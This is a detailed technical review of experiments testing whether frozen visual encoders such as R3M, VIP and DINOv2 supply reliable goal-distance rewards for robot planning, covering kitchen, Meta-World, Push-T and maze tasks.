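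The control is the best evidence in the paper that a frozen encoder's goal distance can guide learning. It shows that VIP's visual input could not have produced the 40% without the reward. It is weaker evidence about why the other encoders failed, because switching encoders changed both the policy's input and its reward. Training a policy with VIP's input and R3M's reward, or the reverse, would have separated the two effects. R3M's good results in imitation learning suggest that its reward was the weaker part, but imitation is an easier test of an input than learning from scratch.

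### The runs that VIP failed

At its best, VIP's planner failed in about 60 of 108 runs (56%). Its objective was designed for this use and trained on 4.3 million frames of human video, but it did not produce a reward that a planner could rely on in a simulated kitchen, even with a goal image from the same scene.

Poor search probably caused some of these failures. VIP's results kept improving with more sequences, so 32 random sequences had missed at least some good plans. Pulling a handle takes a coordinated motion, which random sequences seldom contain. The planning tests in *LIV*, also in this kitchen and with an exact simulator, began with a fixed motion that brought the hand near the object, because exploration was otherwise too hard. *DecisionNCE* (2024), which reuses this planning set-up for goals given in words, also notes how much exploration these tasks demand.

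Other failures may have come from the reward. Ma and colleagues compared the VIP reward at each step of the planner's runs with a carefully tuned reward computed from the simulator's true state. The two correlated highly for at least one camera on eight of the twelve tasks, with R² as high as 0.95, but for no camera on the other four. They also found local minima in the VIP reward, though less severe ones than in R3M's. The comparison can't show whether VIP tracked the object or the arm, because the tuned reward combined the pose errors of both the object and the robot, and added a bonus for approaching the object. An encoder that tracked mainly the arm could have produced much of the correlation.

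Successful runs also need to be compared with a control. In *LIV*'s kitchen tests, R3M's score for how well a scene matches an instruction solved 8.8% of runs with the correct instruction and 12.1% with a random one. R3M had learned to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, which usually differ more, so the planner earned reward by changing anything in the kitchen. That score came from a separate part of R3M and is not a goal distance, so the result does not apply directly to goal distances. But it shows that a planner can open a door in this kitchen by accident, and the VIP experiments include no run with a random goal image. For encoders with low success rates, it is therefore unclear how many successes depended on the goal. VIP's object errors fell, so most of its successes were probably not accidental.

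Later work suggests that time remaining was a sensible target. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner using a learned world model and its published cost function reached 94% of goals at an offset of 25 but only 26% at an offset of 100. With a cost function trained to reflect the time to the goal, it reached 98% at both offsets. On another version of the world model, the time-based function reached 34%, against 70% for a simpler one based on position, because it was more sensitive to drift in the model's predictions. The kitchen tests of VIP involved no such drift. VIP's difficulty there may instead have come from the transfer from human video to a robot arm, but the kitchen results alone can't confirm this.

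The paper does not sort the failed runs by what happened in them. It counts a hand that reached its final pose beside a closed door the same as a knob turned most of the way, an arm stuck against the wrong side of a cupboard, or a run that was on course when its steps ran out. The pose errors are averages, which could fall with any mixture of these failures. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their starting positions were crude, that some made a task much easier than others did, and that they were interested in aggregate behaviour rather than particular tasks. Their results show that the choice of encoder changed how the planner responded to more search, but not how often VIP, the encoder that did best, rewarded an arm in the right place with the object untouched.

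## Encoders trained on human video that followed the hand

Human hands appear throughout the footage used to train R3M and VIP. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ag2Manip* that this makes the two encoders poor rewards for robots, because an encoder that learns about progress from such footage may track the hand instead of the object. Their example is picking up a cup. In a human video the hand and the cup rise together, so a robot may earn reward for raising its hand while the cup is still on the table. They add that a robot often has to move differently from a person, and that the encoder may score the robot's best route as wrong.

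The argument fits R3M's training. An encoder can satisfy R3M's time-contrastive objective with any feature that changes steadily during a clip, and hand position is often the easiest to learn.

### Erasing the person from the training video

To fix this, Li and colleagues trained an encoder on video with the people removed. The videos came from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of household tasks filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. One network marked the pixels that belonged to the person in each frame. A second network replaced them with plausible background (inpainting) and kept the replacement consistent from frame to frame. The edited videos show cups rising and cupboards opening with no person visible.

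They then trained a 50-layer ResNet with R3M's time-contrastive loss. For frames i, j and k in order from one clip and a frame l from another, with S for minus the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

L = −log( e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,l)) )

If the distances from i to j, k and l are 1, 2 and 4, the loss is 0.35. When the three frames from the clip all come before the hand reaches the cup, erasing the hand makes them nearly identical, so S(i,j) and S(i,k) are nearly equal and no encoder can get the loss much below log 2, or 0.69. The encoder can therefore learn from these videos how a cup rises, but very little about reaching for it.

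The reward compares the current view with the starting view. Write d₀ for the goal distance at the start and d for the current one. The reward at each step is

R = exp( (1 + α·I) · (d₀ − d)/d₀ ) − 1

where I is 1 if the view is closer to the goal image than the starting view was, and 0 otherwise, and α is 3. (The printed formula divides by a similarity that is negative, which would punish progress. The version here uses its absolute value.) For a starting distance of 10:

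| Current goal distance | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | −0.18 | 0 | 1.23 | 6.39 |

Five steps at distance 12 lower the total reward by 0.91, less than a single step at distance 8 adds, so a policy that takes a detour can still increase its total reward. But the formula also rewards false matches. If raising an empty hand halves the goal distance, the robot receives a reward of 6.39 at every step.

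### A floating sphere in place of the gripper

Li and colleagues also changed the robot's actions. During learning, a floating sphere with a 2 cm radius replaces the gripper. The policy moves the sphere until it is within 10 cm of a spot where a two-finger gripper could hold the object. The object then attaches to the sphere, and the policy chooses forces instead of positions. Afterwards, a program computes the joint movements that make the real arm follow the same path.

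This change alone solves much of the cup problem. Once a cup has attached to the sphere, raising the sphere raises the cup, whatever the encoder has learned. Any difference from the R3M and VIP results may therefore not be due to the encoder alone.

### Results on 24 simulated tasks

The tests covered ten tasks in FrankaKitchen, eight in ManiSkill and six in PartManip, with nine runs per task (three cameras and three random seeds). Li and colleagues trained all the encoders in the comparison on Epic-Kitchens with the same network design, so the amount of footage can't explain the differences. Their own policy received the simulator's state instead of images, so its encoder affected only the reward.

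| Success rate | FrankaKitchen | ManiSkill | PartManip | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 6.7% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| VIP | 12.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Eureka | 16.7% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Person erased, robot's own actions | 65.6% | 25.0% | 31.5% | 43.5% |
| Full method with a plain similarity reward | 73.3% | 54.2% | 75.9% | 67.6% |
| Full method | 88.9% | 65.3% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

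The headline comparison is 78.7% against 18.5%, but the 18.5% is the score for Eureka, which uses a language model to write the reward as code. (Eureka's results on the individual tasks add up to only 15.7%.) The frozen encoders scored 11.1% and 12.0%.

The counts for individual tasks, out of nine runs, show where each change helped:

| Task | R3M | VIP | Person erased, robot's own actions | Full method |
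|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push drawer shut | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Close door | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Open sliding cabinet | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Turn on switch | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Open microwave | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Pull drawer open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Pick up kettle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Pick up cube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Lift lid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Press button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 50 successes with R3M and VIP, 46 came from pushing a door or drawer shut. A reward that tracked only the arm could produce this pattern, since an arm moving to its position in the goal image will push the door or drawer on the way. But these are also the tasks that a robot is most likely to complete by accident.

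### How much the visual change contributed

The best estimate of the new encoder's contribution comes from the version that used it with the robot's own actions. That version solved 43.5% of runs, 32.4 points more than R3M. Adding the sphere raised the success rate by another 35.2 points, so the new actions contributed at least as much as the new encoder.

The 32.4 points may overstate the encoder's share, because this version also had the shaped reward, and Li and colleagues don't say whether R3M had it too. In the full method, replacing the shaped reward with plain similarity lowered the success rate by 11.1 points. If the shaped reward added as much here and R3M lacked it, the encoder's share would be about 21 points. This estimate is rough because 17 of the 24 successes lost in the full method came from two tasks, turning a switch on and turning it off. Li and colleagues didn't test a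 version that kept the sphere and changed only the encoder. They considered it impractical to compute rewards with an encoder that takes images of a robot when the actions are those of a sphere.

The new encoder helped least with the kind of task in the cup example. On the four tasks that involve lifting something (a kettle, a cube, a household object and a lid), it succeeded in one of 36 runs with the robot's own actions and in 28 with the sphere. These results can't confirm the cup example, but they don't refute the explanation either, because a robot that almost never grasps anything while exploring can't learn to lift, even with a perfect reward.

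### Inferred from success rates, not measured

Li and colleagues inferred hand-following from the training footage and the success of their remedy, but did not measure it. A direct test would compare the change in goal distance when only the hand moves in an image with the change when only the cup moves.

Their own ranking test suggests that hands in the training video were not the only problem. On 72 expert recordings, they measured how well the order of the frames agreed with their similarity to the goal image, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The new encoder scored 0.74, R3M 0.47 and VIP 0.40. CLIP scored 0.49 and an ImageNet ResNet 0.42, although neither had learned from videos of people handling objects. If hand bias were the main reason for R3M's and VIP's low scores, CLIP and the ResNet should have scored clearly higher, unless some other weakness lowered their scores by about as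 much. Sakib and colleagues also measured the arm having more influence than the object in encoders that did not learn from human video.

Chang, Prakash and Gupta had already isolated the effect of erasing hands in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023), though for a learned progress score instead of a goal distance. They trained a network on Epic-Kitchens clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges to estimate from a single image how far a task had progressed. They then tested it on 25 recordings of the same tasks done with a hand-held mechanical grabber. The agreement between estimated progress and frame order was 0.558 with unedited images and 0.605 with the hand or grabber erased. The gain supports the explanation, but it is far smaller than the gap between R3M and Ag2Manip.

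### Later tests of what the encoders use

Two studies examined R3M with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. If R3M simply followed hands, the highlights should fall on the gripper. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that they often fell on irrelevant parts of the scene. *Human-oriented Representation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) also reports that R3M's highlights did not concentrate on the area of contact once the robot had started to handle the object.

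Jiang and colleagues also retrained R3M on robot video. Its highlights then matched the gripper and object better, and policies that used it to imitate demonstrations succeeded more often with grippers. On robot hands with fingers, the policies did worse than those using the original R3M. This suggests the appearance of the hand in the training footage matters. But their measure counts the gripper and the object as one region, so it can't show which one an encoder follows. Highlights also don't show which pixels change a goal distance.

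In the most direct test, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) erased either the hands or the handled object from kitchen videos and asked models to name the action (*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*). They also tested 18 people on a smaller set of clips.

| | Accuracy on unedited video | Points lost without hands | Points lost without the object |
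|---|---|---|---|
| LaViLa (first-person video only) | 18.5% | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Helping Hands (first-person video only) | 23.8% | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| EgoVideo (mixed video) | 22.9% | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| VideoChat2 (mixed video) | 21.6% | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-Video (mixed video) | 26.9% | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| People | 73.6% | 3.1 | 9.7 |

The two models trained only on first-person video relied more on hands, while the other three models and the people relied more on objects. Flaws in the inpainting probably don't explain this, because inpainting part of the background lowered the score of Tateno and colleagues' own model by less than one point. The result supports the first step of Li and colleagues' argument, since LaViLa and Helping Hands were trained on Ego4D, as were the released versions of R3M and VIP. It doesn't test the second step, that hand bias leads to a bad reward, because naming an action involves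 no goal image. The models with mixed training were also larger and differed in design, so the footage may not be the only cause of the difference.

Encoders can also learn from such footage without developing a hand bias. Tateno and colleagues trained another model on the same first-person videos, but hid the hands or the object in many clips and made the model reconstruct them. It lost 7.4 points without hands and 7.7 without the object. *Lift, See, Act* (2026) describes an encoder trained to attend to hands and the objects they touch. In robot scenes, it attended to both the gripper and the object.

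### Information lost with the hand

Erasing the hand can also make an encoder worse. *H2R* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained masked autoencoders on three versions of the same human video and used them for imitation learning on a physical robot hand. Policies succeeded in 40% of trials when the encoder was trained on the unedited video, 30% when the hands were erased, and 60% when a rendered robot was drawn over the erased hands. A second type of policy succeeded in 33%, 28% and 47% of trials, respectively. Imitation makes different demands on an encoder than a reward does, because a policy must locate the robot's hand in the image. Other recent projects that draw in a robot include *HuRo* (2026) and *EmbodiSwap for Zero-Shot Robot Imitation Learning* (Dessalene, Mantripragada and colleagues, 2025).

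*Ag2x2* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Ag2Manip from an overlapping team, found a similar loss in performance when the encoder supplied a reward. It tested 13 simulated two-arm tasks, such as lifting a tray or straightening a rope. The success rate was 15.4% with R3M, 26.5% with VIP and 56.4% with Ag2Manip. A new encoder, trained like Ag2Manip's on video with the hands erased, reached 57.3%. Its success rate rose to 73.5% when it was also given the coordinates of each hand, both in training and in the goal. Information about where the hands should be therefore improves a reward, as long as the encoder doesn't have to learn it from the appearance of human hands. Chang and colleagues had seen a much smaller gain, from 0.605 to 0.614, when they marked the hand's position with a green dot.

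An encoder that ignores the hand may still follow the wrong thing. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (2022), which inspired Ag2Manip's editing step, erased both the person and the robot before comparing their videos, and rewarded the robot for changing the scene during exploration. *VIEW* (2024) tested this method and found that the robot sometimes earned high exploration rewards without moving the object. In Ag2x2, putting a cube into a microwave succeeded in only two of nine runs. Xiong and colleagues explain that the microwave's movement dominated the picture, so the reward depended too little on where the cube was.

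## Meta-World and Push-T: the arm outweighs the object

Sakib and colleagues used a simulator to move the hand and the object separately and see which one affects the goal distance more, which none of the studies covered so far did. In nearly every comparison, a hand 5 cm from its position in the goal image raised the distance more than an object left just short of its target.

They ran these tests in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which one robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and pushes pucks. The planner came from *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of building a world model on a frozen encoder. The Meta-World version they released uses DINOv2 and divides each image into 256 patches. To make a goal image, Terver and colleagues let an expert policy act for 100 steps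 and kept the last frame, which shows the expert's arm in its final pose.

### The exchange rate

Ordinary recordings can't separate the arm from the object, because the object moves only when the arm moves it. Sakib and colleagues instead placed the two independently, using inverse kinematics, a calculation that finds the joint angles that put the hand at a chosen point. They did this for 30 placements in each of eleven tasks, nine with an object to move and two that only require reaching. For each placement they compared two departures from the goal scene. In one, only the hand is wrong, by 5 cm. In the other, only the object is wrong, by the task's success threshold, which is the error at which the task stops counting as done. The exchange rate is the ratio of the resulting distances:

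exchange rate = distance with only the hand 5 cm off / distance with only the object just off target

Suppose the rate for opening a drawer is 5, and call the smaller distance 1:

| State | Task done? | Goal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, hand 5 cm from its pictured place | Yes | 5 |
| Drawer not quite open enough, hand exactly in place | No | 1 |

A planner that minimises the goal distance chooses the second state, even though the hand's position probably doesn't matter to someone who wants the drawer open. The state with the drawer open scores better only if the hand is also close to its position in the goal image. It has to be within 1 cm if the goal distance grows in proportion to the hand's error, or within 2.2 cm if it grows with the square of the error.

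The medians for the nine object tasks covered these ranges:

| Images compared by | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | roughly 2 to 14 |
| CLIP | 1.0 to 16 |

CLIP's 1.0 came from sliding a plate into a cabinet. On the other eight tasks its rate was between 1.9 and 16.

Raw pixels involve no training and still show the imbalance, so it is already present in the images, where the arm covers much more area than the object. The encoders' ranges are mostly lower than the pixels'. Explaining the imbalance therefore doesn't require a hand bias learned from human video, although such a bias could add to it in R3M and VIP, which were not tested.

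The rate depends on some arbitrary choices. Using a hand error of 2.5 cm instead of 5 cm would roughly halve it if the distance grows in proportion to the error, and the lowest encoder rates would then be close to 1. Success thresholds differ between tasks, so a high rate may partly reflect a strict threshold. All the measurements come from one simulator and one camera set-up, in which the robot takes up about half the image. A camera closer to the drawer could give a different rate.

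The rate also compares the hand's error with the error of an object that is almost in place. An untouched drawer is many thresholds away from open, so it changes the image more than a nearly open one does. A rate of 5 therefore doesn't establish that a shut drawer with the arm in position scores better than an open drawer with the hand 5 cm off.

### How much of the distance comes from the robot

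Another measurement is more directly relevant to the untouched drawer. Sakib and colleagues split the squared distance between real start and goal frames by patch. The patches showing the robot filled about half the image but contributed 72 to 79% of the squared distance. On average, a robot patch contributed roughly three times as much as any other patch.

If the squared distance is scaled to start at 100 and the patches contribute independently, moving the arm to its final pose and leaving the drawer shut would reduce it to between 21 and 28. Opening the drawer and returning the arm to its starting pose would leave it between 72 and 79. The first state is much closer to the goal image, although only the second completes the task. The figures are approximate because each patch's embedding also reflects its neighbours, and because the arm hides different parts of the scene as it moves.

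As in the kitchen tests of VIP, the true goal state still has the lowest distance, so the difficulty is in reaching it. A planner can remove most of the distance by moving only the arm to its position in the goal image. To open the drawer, the hand then has to leave that position, go to the handle, pull, and come back, and moving to the handle raises the distance. An arm in its final pose beside a shut drawer is therefore likely to be a local minimum.

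Sakib and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 registers small objects by fitting a linear readout, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, to predict the object's position. The readout's error was 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, small enough to tell a finished task from an unfinished one. The embeddings therefore contain the object's position, but the goal distance adds up all the differences between embeddings, whether or not they matter for the task. Similarly, R3M's embeddings in the kitchen experiments worked well as input to a policy but poorly as a reward.

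Terver and colleagues found that planners built on DINO encoders outperformed those built on V-JEPA encoders, and they credit DINO's finer segmentation of objects. This is compatible with the exchange rates, because an encoder can separate the drawer cleanly from the arm and still produce a distance that depends mostly on the arm.

### No successes in 72 episodes

Sakib and colleagues then ran the planner on six object tasks (pressing a button, pushing a puck, opening a drawer, sliding a plate, opening a faucet and opening a window), with 12 episodes of each. At each decision, CEM drew 300 action sequences in each of 15 rounds. An exact copy of the simulator ran every sequence, which ruled out prediction errors, and the encoder scored only the final frame.

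The planner solved none of the 72 episodes. In two control tasks, it closed a drawer in 100% of episodes and reached a point behind a wall in 96%. (Twelve episodes can't give 96%, so that figure presumably includes further runs.) The controls show that the planner could search well enough to move the arm to its position in the goal image. The reaching task requires only that, and the arm may push a drawer shut on its way, as with R3M and VIP in the Ag2Manip tests.

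The result doesn't contradict the original study of this planner. Terver and colleagues trained their model on 42 Meta-World tasks but reported planning results for only two, 58.2% for reaching a point and 41.6% for reaching behind a wall. Neither task requires moving an object. The gap between 41.6% with a learned world model and 96% with an exact simulator suggests that prediction errors matter even in such tasks, although the two studies used different episodes.

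The planner's short horizon may also explain the zero. Each plan covers 30 simulator steps, but Terver and colleagues say the tasks take at least 60, so no plan could end with the task done and the arm back in the pose shown in the goal image. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the same released models, with learned predictions, and attributed the failures under this protocol to the horizon. In all 44 failures they checked, the first 30 steps of the expert's solution scored no better than the planner's own candidates.

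The two explanations overlap. A much longer plan could include the whole detour to the handle and back, and its last frame would show the finished scene. A distance that weighted the drawer more heavily could reward opening it partway, even within 30 steps. The 72 failures alone can't show which explanation mattered more, and a success rate doesn't show where the arm stopped.

### Changing the cost and changing the target

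Sakib and colleagues also tried several other cost functions, keeping the exact simulator and the same test episodes. The counts below are calculated from their reported success rates.

| What the planner minimised | Object episodes solved, of 72 | Closing a drawer | Reaching behind a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the final goal image | 0 | 100% | 96% |
| Learned estimate of time to the goal (TEMPO) | 0 | 100% | 42% |
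| Image-only cost: reach the object, then change it | 4 | 83% | 67% |
| Cost trained with labels from the simulator's state | 8 | 100% | 58% |
| Progress head, one round of training | 40 | 100% | 92% |
| Progress head, two rounds | 49 | 100% | 83% |
| Distance to a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead | 65 | Not run | Not run |

The progress head is a learned cost function computed from the same frozen DINOv2 features. Before contact it scores how far the hand is from the object, and after contact how far the object is from its goal. After two rounds of training its success rate was 68%, so the encoder, the search and the 30-step plans were evidently good enough to solve most episodes with a better cost function, and they don't explain the 0% success rate.

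This result doesn't prove that the arm's weight in the image distance was the whole problem, because the progress head both stops rewarding the arm for its final pose and gives the planner an intermediate goal of reaching the object. None of the cost functions in the comparison only reduced the weight of the robot's patches. That would isolate the effect of the imbalance, but it might leave the planner with no guidance until the hand happened to touch something.

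TEMPO scored zero even though it was trained to estimate time, which VIP's objective also targets. Sakib and colleagues attribute the result to the arm's travel time, which still dominates the estimate. A cost function that tracks time can therefore have the same fault as one that tracks appearance if the arm's movement takes up most of the recording.

The progress head also depended on its training data. The cost function trained with labels from the simulator's state succeeded only on sliding the plate. Success rose sharply when training included states that the planner had reached, which demonstrations largely leave out. But on opening a drawer, the progress head solved 10 of 12 episodes after one round of this training and only 3 after two.

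The last row of the table uses the original distance with a different goal image. At each point, the planner aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of that episode. It solved 65 of 72 episodes: 6 of 12 on pushing the puck and 59 of 60 on the other five tasks.

The arm still affected the distance more than the object did in this test, but this did little harm. A frame 20 steps ahead may show the hand on the handle, and the next one may show the hand a little further back with the drawer partly open. To match those arm poses in order, the hand has to follow the route of the demonstration, which opens the drawer. Choosing better arm poses nearly solved the problem, which supports the idea that the planner had failed because it was matching the arm's final pose.

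It fits the horizon explanation equally well, because a 30-step plan can reach 20 steps ahead. It is also an upper bound and not a usable method, since it needs a recording of the episode the robot has to solve. Sakib and colleagues did not repeat the control tasks with these targets.

### The learned predictor and the short tasks

The progress head almost never succeeded with a learned world model. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions, which do not capture fine details of contact. A finger that hooks the drawer handle and one that misses it may be only a few millimetres apart and produce almost the same predicted embedding, but only the first opens the drawer.

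Jia and colleagues measured how much such errors matter for the ordinary goal distance. To build short Meta-World tasks, they took the 30-step stretch of an expert recording in which the object moved most and used the end of that stretch as the goal, so a good plan existed and was short enough for the planner to find. For each plan, they computed the goal distance once from the predicted outcome and once from the image the simulator produced.

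On real outcomes, a successful plan had a smaller distance than a failed one 94% of the time. On predicted outcomes, this was true 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The known solution, whose real distance is zero, had a predicted distance of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans that CEM chose. In all 68 failures, the real distance was larger than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. In one door-opening episode, the predicted image showed the door open, but the real door stopped halfway.

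A search through thousands of plans tends to select those whose outcomes the model overrates most. When Jia and colleagues quadrupled the size of the search, the predicted distance fell on 108 of 112 tasks with one of the two models, but the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43. More search had also failed to help R3M and the ResNet in the simulated kitchen, but there the simulator was exact and the fault lay in the reward. Jia and colleagues measured the plain goal distance, but the progress head received its input from the same kind of predictor. The progress head may have had an additional problem if it was trained only on embeddings of real images.

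Success in the comparison that gave the 94% required both the hand and the object to finish within 5 cm of their target positions, so a distance that followed mainly the arm would also do well. The 94% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the distance is sound when the predictions are right, and weaker evidence against the exchange rates.

The separate counts for hand and object are harder to reconcile with a planner that always favours the arm. With the DINO-WM model, the object ended in the right place on 80 of 112 tasks, but the object and the hand were both right on only 45. That leaves about 35 tasks where the object was right and the hand was not. One of the seven task types was plain reaching, which probably inflates the count of 80. Even so, these runs mostly show the opposite of an arm that reaches its goal pose while the object stays untouched. The short tasks start at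 or shortly before the moment the object moves, so the arm can't easily approach its goal pose without bringing the object along. The 20-step targets probably worked for the same reason.

Even for the arm, prediction errors don't always fully explain failures. In simulated reaching tests, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) compares the goal distance of V-JEPA 2.1 with that of a model that represents objects separately. Even when computed from real images rather than predicted ones, V-JEPA 2.1's distance followed the hand's true distance to its goal less closely. Changing the predictor raised V-JEPA 2.1's success rate from 35.2% to 58.3%, still below the object-based model's 86.1%. An encoder's distance can therefore give the arm a lot of weight and still measure its position imprecisely.

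### When the hand itself is the problem

Terver and colleagues also tested planners in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, where success at picking objects up was low. They attribute this to slight errors in the estimated position of the hand, which are enough to miss the grasp when the object is small. Giving the arm less weight in the planning objective would presumably make this problem worse rather than fix it.

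Placing an object went somewhat better, with 30.7% success for Terver and colleagues' best model. The object starts in the gripper and moves with the hand, so a distance dominated by the arm still rewards useful movement. They did not vary the arm and the object independently, so their results can't confirm or refute the exchange rates, which come from one group's work.

In Meta-World tests that Terver and colleagues ran without readings of the robot's own position, the arm came near its goal and then oscillated, because small movements there hardly changed the image embedding. The exchange rate is only a ratio, so an encoder can give a hand error several times the weight of an object error and still register both weakly. Terver and colleagues then added the robot's measured position to the cost, which made the arm more precise but also gave it still more weight.

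### Push-T

Push-T has a disc and a T-shaped block but no arm, and the goal image shows where both should end up. Sakib and colleagues used the LeWM encoder, which was trained on this task, so unfamiliar images can't explain its errors. On goals 150 steps away, where LeWM solved only 5% of episodes, the planner often moved the disc into place but left the block behind. The block ended closer to its goal pose in only 28% of the planner's 25-step decisions.

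They then tested whether the goal distance could rank states by the block's progress alone, measured as its position error plus its rotation error. It ordered 54% of pairs correctly, against 50% for chance. The same distance had ordered 74% of pairs correctly six moves from the goal when progress was measured over the whole scene. As in Meta-World, the embedding did contain information about the object, since linear readouts recovered the block's position with an R² of 0.98 and its angle with 0.92, where 1 would be perfect.

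The 54% needs some caution, because the published figures don't fit together. As a comparison, Sakib and colleagues ranked the same states by the number of moves between them in a network of recorded frames, and report 68% for that measure. Split by how far the block was from its goal, the results were:

| Block's distance from its goal | Goal distance | Moves through recorded frames |
|---|---|---|
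| Near | 80% | 78% |
| Middle | 50% | 55% |
| Far | 53% | 53% |

The recorded frames lead by at most 5 points in any row, so no average of these rows can give a gap of 14 points. Unless the split left out some of the pairs, at least one of the figures is wrong. Judging by these rows, the goal distance seems to track the block well when the block is nearly in place and barely at all otherwise.

The reason the block has so little effect on the distance is also less clear in Push-T than in Meta-World, where the robot fills half the image. The disc in Push-T is smaller than the block. Sakib and colleagues say that the moving disc dominates the changes in the image, but they don't report how much moving the disc affects the distance compared with moving the block. Training may contribute, because LeWM learns embeddings that it can predict from the robot's actions, and every action moves the disc,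 while only some move the block.

A comparison on Push-T separates two explanations that the 20-step targets in Meta-World leave mixed. The planner aimed for a recorded frame three moves ahead on a route to the goal, pieced together from many recordings. It succeeded 30% of the time when the route could jump freely between recordings, and 72% when jumps carried a penalty, so that the route mostly followed real pushes. A typical jump moved the block by 22 pixels without any recorded push. The planner could move the disc to its position in the next frame, but that didn't bring the block to its own position there. A nearby goal image therefore isn't enough by itself, and matching the disc's position helps only if the movement also pushes the block.

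The same method worked less well on a cube-grasping task, where the success rate rose from 26% to 39%. In 15 of 40 failures with the freely jumping routes, the robot never touched the cube. Roughly following a recorded arm movement may be enough for a push, but a grasp requires more precision.

*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang) attributes some Push-T failures to a different cause. Many planners score the end of a long plan but carry out only its beginning, so the robot replans before it reaches the scored state. Scoring the last step that the robot carries out fixed Push-T on standard tasks. This mismatch can't explain the 5% success rate, because LeWM carried out its whole plan before replanning in those runs. Using a longer plan and scoring it by its closest approach to the goal raised success only to 9%.

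The number of steps to the goal matters more. Terver and colleagues reached 70.2% on Push-T by choosing goals within the planner's horizon, and they note that their planners do not solve farther ones well. Jia and colleagues also used goals 30 steps away, with frozen DINOv2 features. The planner put the block in place in 79 of 96 episodes, and both the block and the disc in 62, so in half of its 34 failures only the disc was out of place. In 29 of the failures, the encoder distance to the goal was lower for a known solution than for any plan the search had tried, so the planner had missed a good push that its cost would have rewarded. When the goals were 60 steps away, the cost rated a failed plan at least as good as the known solution in about half of the failures.

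## Mazes and walls: rewards that go flat or point the wrong way

These navigation tasks have no robot arm. In most of them, a ball or dot has to reach a target in a maze seen from above, and the goal image shows it at the target. Little else in the picture changes, so the reward can't be distorted by how heavily the encoder weighs the arm against the object. The goal distance still goes flat or points the wrong way in these tasks, often within a few moves of the goal.

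In a simple example, two rooms are separated by a wall with a doorway at the bottom. The goal is in the right-hand room, 2 m from the wall and 8 m above the doorway. The ball starts at the same height in the left-hand room, also 2 m from the wall. Suppose the encoder is unusually good, so that its goal distance equals the straight-line distance between the ball and the goal.

| Position of the ball | Metres left to travel | Goal distance |
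|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Against the wall, level with the goal | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Halfway to the doorway | 12.4 | 5.0 |
| In the doorway | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Halfway from the doorway to the goal | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The ball can halve its goal distance by rolling into the wall, but this barely shortens its route to the goal. Every move from there towards the doorway raises the distance, so that spot is a local minimum. A planner that scores only the end of each plan would have to plan more than 14 m ahead before a plan through the doorway scored better than staying at the wall.

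With real encoders, the reward goes flat in places as well as pointing the wrong way. Comparing raw pixels is the simplest example. Suppose the ball covers 50 pixels in each image and its two positions don't overlap. The current view and the goal image then differ in exactly 100 pixels, whether those positions are 1 m or 10 m apart, so the pixel distance doesn't show which direction leads to the goal.

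### Ranking accuracy a few moves from the goal

Sakib and colleagues measured how quickly the direction disappears. They compared six ways of representing an image: four pretrained, frozen encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2), the task-trained LeWM encoder, and raw pixels averaged down to a 32 by 32 grid. They linked recorded frames whose true positions were close together and counted the links, or hops, between each frame and the goal. Each hop is at most about five simulator steps long. They then ran their ranking test on pairs of neighbouring frames for 200 goals per maze.

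| Correct rankings, range over the six | One hop from the goal | Six hops from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Medium (corridors) | 85–98% | 52–65% |
| Two-Room (two rooms and a doorway) | 88–99% | 50–57% |

Accuracy fell below 55% (chance is 50%) somewhere between five and ten hops. At twelve hops on PointMaze-Medium, LeWM ranked 44% of pairs correctly, so its distance pointed away from the goal slightly more often than toward it. A goal 200 steps away in that maze is typically 34 hops away, far outside the range in which any of the six gave useful directions.

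The hop counts come from a graph that Sakib and colleagues built, so they also ran a simpler test without one, comparing the next recorded frame with the previous one. On PointMaze-Medium, the next frame was closer to the goal by LeWM distance 98% of the time when the goal was three five-step moves ahead, 66% at six moves and 32% at ten. On Two-Room the figures were 62%, 56% and 56%. The 32% may overstate the reversal, because a recorded path that wanders off and comes back would produce a low figure even with a perfect distance. The graph test uses true positions and doesn't have this weakness.

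Raw pixels involve no training, yet their accuracy decayed in the same way as the encoders', so a shortage of robot images or a poor training objective can't be the whole explanation. Over ten epochs of training on a larger maze, LeWM's accuracy at six hops rose only from 55% to 57%, while raw pixels scored 59%.

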